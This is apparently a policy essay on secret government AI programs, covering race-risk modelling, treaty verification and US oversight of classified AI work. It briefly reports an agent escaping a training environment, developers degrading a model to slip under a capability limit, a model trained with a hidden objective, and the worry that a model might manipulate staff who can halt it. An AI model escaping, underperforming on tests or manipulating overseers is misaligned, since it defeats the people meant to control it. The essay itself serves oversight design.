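The added chance *q* depends on how close the race is and how long the rules delay the labs. A rough model shows the pattern. Let *m* be the number of months by which the labs are expected to beat the rival, *d* the delay from regulation, and *s* the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

*q* = Φ((*d* − *m*)/*s*) − Φ(−*m*/*s*)

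where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table assumes a delay of three months and a standard deviation of 12, which means that the true gap is within a year of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

| Expected position | Rival first without the rules | Rival first with the rules | Added chance | Loss if *h* is 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs 24 months ahead | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
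| Labs 3 months ahead | 40.1% | 50.0% | 9.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Rival 24 months ahead | 97.7% | 98.8% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

Rules that remove 3 points of risk are clearly worthwhile if either side is far ahead, but in the close race they add as much risk as they remove. The length of the delay matters as much as the size of the lead. In the close race, a one-month delay would add about 1 point of risk, and a six-month delay about 6.

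If the rival is far ahead, the rules will probably also remove less than 3 points of risk, because some of the danger comes from whichever system is first. But removing even 1 point would still exceed the loss of 0.3.

In this model, greater secrecy makes a delay matter less in a close race. If the rival is so well hidden that the standard deviation is 24 months instead of 12, the close-race loss falls by half, to 1.5 points, because a three-month delay is less likely to decide the outcome when the rival's position is less certain. The extra uncertainty also makes a big lead less safe and raises the loss in the first row from 0.5 to about 1 point, but that is still well below 3. In general, the added chance cannot reach 10 points unless the rules delay the labs by at least a quarter of the standard deviation, which is three months in the table and six if the uncertainty is twice as large.

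The public race between American and Chinese companies looks close. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, points out that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, came fourth among the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had compared. Together with estimates that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind, this ranking gives proponents a real reason to worry about long delays. But this evidence concerns companies that publish their models, so the worry would be about as strong if China had no secret program.

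### Whether a trailing side can catch up

Proponents can reply that no lead is safe for long. DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI's comparable model, o1 (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025, *Silent Saboteurs*). A rival that looks two years behind could catch up by finding a better algorithm or stealing a model. Rules that seemed to do little harm when the lead was large might then turn out to have done much more.

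This is a good reason to doubt the first row of the table, but it also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the labs' speed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a US economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as "fast followers" that can build on American work. If a follower learns mainly by copying, delaying the leader also leaves the follower with less to copy. A three-month delay from regulation might then reduce the American lead by only one or two months, whereas a secret program that works mainly from its own discoveries would gain the full three.

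If the rival is secretly ahead, proponents can instead argue that rules would keep the labs from catching up. The last row of the table suggests that this effect is usually small, because three months rarely matter when the gap is two years. The trailing side would gain more from learning what the leader knows, and racing blindly is unlikely to teach it much about that.

### The case for regulating anyway

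In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea that America must run as fast as possible because China won't slow down "complete BS". That goes too far if the race is close. Proponents of racing can accept that harms at home don't depend on a rival and still argue that those harms are small compared with losing to an authoritarian state. But to use that argument against a particular rule, they need an estimate of how much the rule raises the chance of losing, and the officials' warnings don't include one.

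Security rules can help the American side win the race. Stealing a private American model might save a Chinese program about five months. If better security delayed the labs by one month but prevented an otherwise certain theft, the American side would gain four months overall. It would break even if the chance of theft were one in five. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated every American lab, which suggests that the chance is higher.

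The best reply is that a law demanding immediate protection against the most capable states could cause years of delay, as Karnofsky's account implies. But plenty of other measures would cause less delay, including what Karnofsky calls the "unsexy" side of security, many small improvements that protect against a wide range of threats.

Opponents of regulation also fear that rules causing little delay will lead to rules causing much more. Once an agency exists to read safety plans, lawmakers may give it the power to stop a training run. Anthropic itself wrote that it might not be able to maintain stricter safeguards on its own. These concerns are a reason to judge each new power by the delay it would cause. Incident reports cause almost none, so the fear of stricter rules is a weak reason to reject them.

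The last difficulty, specific to secret programs, is that a country can't tell whether it is ahead of a hidden rival, so it can always justify going faster, as American officials did during the missile gap. In a race against a visible rival, it can see whether it is winning and ease off if it is far ahead. MIRI discusses a similar danger in a proposal for international authorities to run a supervised AI project that would show how far a covert one might have got. One of its researchers sometimes sees this as sensible security testing, and at other times as asking the good side to "chase a ghost off of a cliff".

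Proponents reasonably answer that a country that can't see its rival's progress should keep a bigger lead as a precaution. A lead may also help diplomacy. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. But if officials refuse to give up any of the lead because an unseen rival might exist, no lead will ever be large enough to allow the safeguards it was supposed to make possible.

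## Writing an international agreement that covers secret programs

Governments that refuse to slow down alone might still accept limits that also bind their rivals. The drafters of such an agreement must first decide whether it will bind only companies, or also governments and their agencies.

### Whom to bind

An agreement among companies is easier to reach than one among states. The frontier labs are few and publicly known, and no military has to admit foreign inspectors. But such an agreement could produce a hidden state lead. Suppose the labs stop at an agreed level of capability while a secret state program two years behind them continues. If the program keeps up the labs' old pace, it would pass that level in two years, while a rival 90 days behind would pass it in 90 days.

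Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, each member government promises not to make chemical weapons and must also forbid everyone under its jurisdiction to make them. A similar AI agreement would apply to any model above a set level, whether a lab, a contractor or an intelligence agency trained it.

Nuclear inspections have a loophole that AI negotiators should avoid. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. Few states have nuclear submarines, so the loophole has mattered little. A similar exemption for AI would matter a great deal, because a spy agency could say that almost any model it trained was for analysis or defense.

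A state with a secret program also needs a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares several possible arrangements and finds that access to advanced AI chips is the main incentive in each. That could attract China, which is short of them. It would be a weak incentive for the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and for any state that had got ahead through better algorithms.

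### The proposals of autumn 2026

Most recent proposals start with companies. On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The two executives did not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

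Anthropic and OpenAI both fear that a careful lab will fall behind without shared rules. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". The same argument applies to states. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and that stake would give a state agency a reason to continue after the labs had stopped.

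OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

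Anthropic's chief science officer responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three drawbacks of a limit based on this score. The score ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Developers could easily game the score, and limiting it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

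Gaming the test would be a particular problem with a state agency. A developer trying to stay under the limit would need to make its model look worse, which is easier than making it look better. It could submit an older version or slightly degrade the model's predictions before the test. An inspector with full training records might notice, but inspectors can't test a model if its existence is kept secret from them.

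The US government's arrangement is also with companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord from September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes that each lab first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators are the main way of checking that labs keep their promises, but an intelligence agency would be much less willing to let them in.

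In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on chips.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this relies too much on slowing down at home. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. To judge that speed, it would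 need to know how far China had got, including in secret.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's elements.

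The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so the compact could reach the state programs that matter most. But any government can endorse human control without changing anything inside its spy agencies. The compact would affect secret programs only if it made agencies report their own accidents and accept independent checks. So far, debate in Parliament has started with the labs. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP asks about companies that use AI to improve AI, and Burnham replies with a letter from AISI about the same practice.

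As a more practical first step, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing now makes sense even if no treaty is in sight, because some of the necessary technology still has to be developed.

### Six ways to check

Inspectors verify an AI agreement by checking the data centers a state has declared, looking for undeclared ones, and watching the people who could do forbidden research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" that states could combine for these purposes.

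| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside AI chips** | Unreported work on chips that have the features | Older chips, and chips with a hidden flaw from an untrusted supplier |
| **Taps on the network between chips** | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Any site without a tap |
| **Power meters and other sensors** | Chips that do more work than the operator declared | Small discrepancies, and any site without sensors |
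| **Whistleblower programs** | False declarations and hidden sites | Programs with few, loyal staff |
| **Interviews with staff** | Stories that do not match | People who lie well or know little |
| **National intelligence** | False declarations and hidden sites | Well-protected programs; its evidence is also hard to show to others |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance if states implemented it fully. They expect a determined state to be able to get around the three that use hardware until researchers make substantial progress, and full implementation of those three is a long way off. The three that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

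### Checking declared data centers

Suppose a government declares that one of its data centers spent March training a model. The operators save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code they used between copies. Inspectors choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training on a small cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the operators had falsified 1 percent of the intervals, a check of 300 would include at least one falsified interval about 95 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95.

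This test cannot reveal a second job that the operators left out of the records. To find one, inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work the chips did, then subtract the declared work. Every such estimate has some error. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, an error of 5 percent everywhere could leave 10 million of them free for undeclared work, far more than any state could plausibly keep at secret sites. But a state would have to take a little capacity from each of many data centers to exploit that error, and chips spread so widely are hard to use for a single training run.

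*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin School report, examines two other approaches. In the first, both sides inspect the hardware and code together. The second is verifiable confidential computing, in which secure hardware can prove which program it ran without revealing the program's data. Both can expose a false claim about a machine that inspectors can reach, but they don't help with machines the inspectors don't know about.

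The Oxford Martin report also discusses how certain one state must be that another is complying, and notes that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. An agreement might therefore succeed without checking everything. For example, one that forbids only enormous training runs can tolerate errors that would ruin an agreement to stop research altogether.

### Searching for undeclared ones

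The search for hidden data centers would start with chips, because only a few factories make advanced ones. If every manufacturer reported its output, inspectors could subtract the chips at declared sites and those scrapped by their owners, and the remainder would be unaccounted for. This method could work well for chips made after an agreement began, but less well for those already sold, since smuggling has left even how many chips China now has uncertain.

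The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China. Supplementary material to the scenario considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. The project is 80 percent confident that, if both governments were competent, China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

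With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the total.

A quarter of 1 percent is 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days under the assumptions Berg and Ho used for a national project. That is nearly nine times the compute used to train Grok 3. At the density of today's largest American sites, the chips would need between 420 and 630 megawatts, which a state could divide among five to seven sites small enough for outsiders to miss. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was higher, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not far below what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That estimate does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project.

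The danger of such a project depends on what the agreement lets everyone else do. If legal projects continue to grow under supervision, a covert one with 0.25 percent of the compute will probably stay well behind them. If the agreement stops everyone at a fixed level, the covert project only has to be big enough to pass that level, whatever its share of the compute.

The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Their range also assumes that the US government carries out its side of the plan well, and a government that enforced its chip rules badly would miss more.

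Critics of the scenario worry less about chips than about algorithms, which could leak to a covert project from the rest of the world. One of its defenders agrees that algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not. The plan lets the world's compute grow but tightly restricts research into better algorithms, so there is less to leak.

Leaks alone would not put the covert project ahead. Suppose the largest legal project had a tenth of the world's compute, or 20 million H100-equivalents. A covert project with 500,000 could get the same algorithms through leaks, but it would have only a fortieth as much compute. The greater danger is that it would use methods that the agreement keeps legal projects from using. One critic asks what would stop it from rediscovering them, and notes that by a common estimate the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one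 H100. If someone found algorithms as efficient as the brain's, 500,000 chips would be an enormous amount of compute. Estimates for the brain vary widely, however, and nobody knows how hard such algorithms would be to find.

The researcher Tom Davidson has a different objection. If the world keeps building chips but does not use them to improve AI, the chips become "dry tinder" that governments could quickly use in a race if the agreement collapsed. A cap on compute instead of algorithms would avoid this and be easier to enforce, but it would reduce legal projects' advantage over a covert one.

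### Watching people and research

Much AI research needs so few chips that no search for data centers would find it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents each, or around 10^21 operations. Eight H100s at 40 percent of their theoretical speed could perform that many operations in under four days. At $35,000 a chip, they would cost $280,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

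Baker and colleagues do not try to. Their methods cover thousands of chips used for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary research.

Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in a large model, and some of the most important methods have benefits that vary with scale. A covert team would eventually need more chips to be sure of an idea, which would make it easier to detect. The need for more chips protects best against academics and small companies, but a state with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 60,000 eight-chip experiments at once and still have the hardware to try the best ideas in a larger model.

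Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms for checking on research:

- Twelve apply mainly to organizations that have declared themselves, such as keeping auditors on site or having AI review their code. They could catch a lab that broke the rules, but not an agency that never declared itself.
- Five check what declared chips are doing. They could catch a forbidden experiment on those chips and would miss one anywhere else.
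- Three try to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from being developed or spreading. They would slow a covert project that relied on copying, but not one that made its own discoveries.
- Eight are aimed at covert projects. They are whistleblowing, interviews, international search warrants, lie detection, sting operations, two kinds of intelligence gathering, and public orders from leaders to comply.

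Fewer than a third of the mechanisms are meant to find secret programs, and some of those are weak. For example, American intelligence agencies give their staff polygraph tests, but scientists have not shown that these are reliable for screening. Scher suggests that even a weak sign could justify a closer look, but this is true only if inspectors can handle many false alarms.

A ban would also deter many researchers before anyone had to catch them. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level if governments made it a crime. That guess is plausible for companies and their investors, but a ban would probably deter people in a secret state program less, because they would be working for the government that was supposed to prosecute them.

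Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority among measures against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family.

Such offers work better against large programs. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting the program in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be about 63 percent. With 50 employees, it would be only about 5 percent. AI that does research could make secret programs much safer from whistleblowers by replacing employees. Inspectors could closely monitor the AI systems, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people, but they would first have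 to find the systems.

States could combine several of these methods, but together they may miss more programs than their separate odds suggest. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each have a 50 percent chance of exposing a program. If those chances were independent, all three would miss it only 12.5 percent of the time. But suppose half of all programs are careless and half are careful, and each method has an 80 percent chance of exposing a careless program and a 20 percent chance of exposing a careful one. Each method still finds 50 percent of programs overall, but all three now miss 26 percent, and nearly all of those are careful ones.

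### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans governments from developing or keeping biological weapons. It then broke the convention on a huge scale, expanding its own program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

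In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

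This history suggests that one whistleblower per 1,000 people each year is far too optimistic for a closed society. Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people, so at that rate about 30 would have come forward every year. But the first senior scientist reached the West only after some 15 years. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and few could travel abroad. Rewards and asylum would have done little for people who had no way to get a message out.

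Inspections might also have weakened one of the program's justifications. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret program too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

### Inspectors who saw only what Iraq declared

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers, and they discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years.

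The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers. The Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, requires a state to report much more about its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. They can also swab surfaces for the tiny traces of uranium that enrichment leaves, which are hard to clean up. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but no country has to accept it.

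AI inspectors would benefit from rights of access similar to those of nuclear inspectors, but they would have nothing comparable to uranium dust samples. Wiping a server removes most of the evidence of what it trained, and the chips look the same afterward. Inspectors would have to rely on records, staff and power bills instead.

The opposite error later occurred in Iraq. Inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no evidence that it had revived its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway, largely on the grounds that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and found no active program. Many officials had given the inspectors' findings too little weight, partly because of Iraq's earlier deception.

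The two cases suggest different ways an AI agreement could fail. If the Manchester Compact became a statement of principle that governments enforced on themselves, a secret program could ignore it, as Biopreparat ignored the bioweapons convention. An agreement that put excellent sensors in declared data centers but gave inspectors no right to go anywhere else would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

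### When monitoring reveals too much

Governments are less willing to sign an agreement that lets inspectors go anywhere, though such access is the obvious way to find secret programs. An inspector who can search an intelligence agency for a secret AI program may also learn whom the agency spies on and how. The search might also help a rival steal the model. A government with no covert project could refuse for these reasons, and others would struggle to tell whether it was protecting ordinary secrets or hiding a violation.

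Governments have reason to fear that inspections will expose their secrets. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UN inspection teams in Iraq. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would put its biodefense work and its companies' trade secrets at risk without catching cheats.

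Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried to deal with secret programs by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the host has no right to refuse. The host may, however, protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. That compromise would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, because inspectors would need to examine the computers. As Scher notes, no government has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether it would work against a powerful state.

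Baker and colleagues would reduce the problem with technology that gives inspectors only the answer they need. For example, a sealed device could report that a data center had trained no model above the limit, without revealing its models or data. Both sides would have to examine the device closely, because each would suspect the other of using it to spy or cheat. Scher similarly suggests software that would screen a lab's code and report only violations.

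Once these methods work, they will be well suited to declared data centers. They help much less in finding undeclared ones, because inspectors may have to enter a secret building to learn that it has nothing to do with AI. Counting chips at the factory and monitoring by satellite expose far fewer secrets, and arms control treaties have forbidden interference with satellite monitoring since the 1970s. Governments are therefore likely to accept these two methods first, although neither would find a small team with a good algorithm.

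### Who is ahead on the day of signing

An agreement works best if every secret program is behind the labs when it takes effect. It then has to keep them behind, and a rough calculation shows how long that might last. Suppose a covert project can use a tenth of the compute that went into the labs' last model before the limits took effect. To match that model, the project needs algorithms ten times as efficient. If better algorithms halve the necessary compute every eight months, it can match the model in about 27 months.

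The 27-month figure assumes that algorithms improve as fast as they did when the whole industry worked on them. If a ban cut research to a tenth of its former level and progress slowed in proportion, the covert project would need about 22 years. The true figure could be much lower, because one well-run program might use its researchers better than the industry did, and AI could do much of the work. But the gap between 27 months and 22 years is why Scher wants limits on research as well as on chips.

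A secret program that already leads when the agreement is signed is much harder to deal with. A limit set at the labs' current level would hold its competitors below the level it had already reached. Its government would have a strong motive to sign, stay silent and keep the lead. The search for data centers would also be less likely to find the program, because training would be over and using a finished model can take far fewer chips.

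A government could also disclose a secret program voluntarily, as South Africa did. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and revealed the program in 1993. IAEA inspectors then compared the country's production records with its remaining uranium and concluded that nothing significant was missing. An AI agreement could encourage similar disclosures by giving governments a period to declare secret models without penalty.

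Inspectors could not confirm that a government had given up a secret AI model as they can with enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and which they can weigh. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so a government could delete them in front of inspectors and still have another copy. Other countries might do better to let the government keep a declared model under supervision than to demand a deletion they could never verify. But many of them would find it hard to let a state that had hidden its program keep the best AI.

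The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more dangerous if a deal takes effect after AI has taken over most AI research, because a small hidden program could then improve quickly with few people. That favors signing a modest agreement soon, even if it does little more than count chips, and adding stronger inspections later, as the IAEA did after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

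## Placing safeguards inside government programs

Until an international agreement exists, only people a government lets in can look inside its secret AI program. In a democracy, they can include elected politicians, auditors and outside scientists as well as the program's own staff. They matter a great deal because the main AI laws hardly apply to government agencies. The United States has all the usual channels of oversight and a long record of how they work for secret programs.

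### Who would learn of a secret program

| Channel | Who learns what | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence committees** | Some members of Congress and their staff learn of major activities | Usually before or soon after the start | Nothing directly, but they can hold hearings and write laws |
| **Budget control** | The committees that approve spending learn what the money is for | Each year, before agencies spend it | Anything that needs new money |
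| **Inspectors general** | An agency's auditors can read its records | Often months or years later | Nothing, but they report to Congress |
| **Cleared evaluators** | Outside experts learn what a model can do | When the agency invites them | Nothing, unless a rule requires their approval |
| **Whistleblowing** | Inspectors general and Congress learn what an employee saw | When someone comes forward | Nothing directly |
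| **Executive rules** | The White House and agency heads learn what the rules make staff report | Before use, if the rules say so | Anything, but a president can also drop the rules |

The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. For covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, the president must also approve each operation in writing and normally notify the committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may notify only eight congressional leaders. Neither the committees nor these leaders can veto an operation.

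Notifying someone about a secret program doesn't help much if they can't evaluate it. In 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's secret warrantless surveillance, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator briefed on a secret AI model without help from staff would have at least as much trouble.

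Control of the budget is Congress's strongest power because agencies need money before they can act, but it has failed before. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while only a few congressional leaders knew what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, agreed not to investigate the project, and he learned the details only after he became president. In the 1980s Congress banned military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, but Reagan administration officials funded the rebels anyway with profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

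A program that needs billions of dollars for chips would be hard to hide from the committees that approve its funding. But retraining a lab's model to refuse fewer requests costs so little that it might never appear as a separate budget item.

Inspectors general see more detail, but they see it later. They can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from staff (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the secrets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, can also investigate. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough technical expertise to test an AI project's safety work. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to the officials they watch. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed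 about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

Outside evaluators with security clearances could supply the expertise, if they had enough access. The research organization Forethought, in its work on AI and coups, cites an experiment in which several teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Teams that could examine the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An agency that lets evaluators question its model for a week may therefore learn little about whether the model is safe. It can also choose evaluators it likes and stop inviting the others.

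The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better model, though no such board exists for secret AI. It is an independent body of up to five experts that oversees American nuclear weapons plants. Its members have a legal right to enter the plants, and the Energy Department must answer their recommendations, although it can reject them.

Employees may know about a danger long before an auditor does. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back until about three weeks after the deadline.

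These whistleblower laws are poorly suited to concerns about AI. An urgent concern cannot be a difference of opinion about policy, and an agency could describe a dispute over AI risk that way. Laws that protect contractors and federal employees from retaliation usually cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a report would make a catastrophe less likely.

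### What remains of the 2024 rules

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which applied mainly to the government, not to companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess the risks of others before going ahead.

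None of those rules is still in force. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". An older Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons survives. Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to update it and to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, with a classified annex. He told them to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, which could bring back some testing and risk assessment.

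The new memorandum requires AI that is reliable and controllable, forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible. But it doesn't set the tests that a model must pass. Those are to come in later documents, written by the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, among others, so the agencies most likely to run a secret program are writing its tests. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC, a Washington privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect people's rights. The complaint is fair, although the classified annex might contain more.

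NSPM-11 also allows agencies to develop AI internally when a commercial product won't do, and it orders a plan for secure government computing centers. So an agency that trained its own secret model would be acting within the president's policy. Agencies appear to have been behind in June, when Trump told them in the same document to buy models faster to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff.

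Congress can make rules that a president cannot rescind alone. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The provision concerns weapons, so it would do little about a secret model that broke codes or did AI research. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on the new memorandum.

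### Secrecy on top of opacity

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes secret government much harder to oversee. Outsiders can't see how officials make classified decisions, and officials often can't see how an AI system reached its recommendation. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name and in an earlier Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*.

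Government secrecy and the difficulty of explaining an AI's output make each other worse. Suppose an AI tool wrongly marks someone as a terrorist. If its use were public, the person could sue, journalists could look for similar cases, and researchers could test the tool for a pattern of errors. When the program is secret, the person may never learn that the tool exists. An inspector with security clearance can read the file but may find only a score, with no reasons that anyone could check. If the official who relied on the tool blames the tool, and the engineers blame the data, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

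Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, because fewer outsiders challenge them. A review in Lawfare credits Deeks with showing in detail how the double black box obstructs accountability in practice, and notes two cases in the book where public opposition made an agency change its plans. Such pressure is limited, however, because people can only oppose programs they have heard of.

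Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. For a secret model, such a law might require the president to approve the training run in writing and tell the committees before it starts. That would reveal the program earlier than an audit could. A less ambitious law would require only regular reports, which Congress already requires for some cyber operations and surveillance. Deeks also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, which would help with the problem Rockefeller described.

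Deeks also looks beyond Congress, to allies and technology companies. An ally that shares intelligence with the United States may learn about an AI tool and refuse to take part in its use, and a company can refuse to supply one. This pressure works only while agencies need outside help, so it is strongest in a state lag. An agency that had trained a better model than any lab's could ignore the labs' objections.

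### Seven features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has brought all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive work, into one project under its control. The paper takes no position on whether this would be wise. It proposes seven safety features:

1. Information escalation: technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a danger list. Urgent reports would travel through something like CRITIC, a government alert system that cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff could also file a formal dissent and have someone else argue it, so that they stayed anonymous.
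2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted at once by asking a designated colleague. That colleague would have no dealings with the model, which might otherwise manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could order a halt too.
3. Board oversight: a board of civilian experts, with powers granted by Congress, would decide whether the project could train a larger model or start using one internally. Before each step, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.
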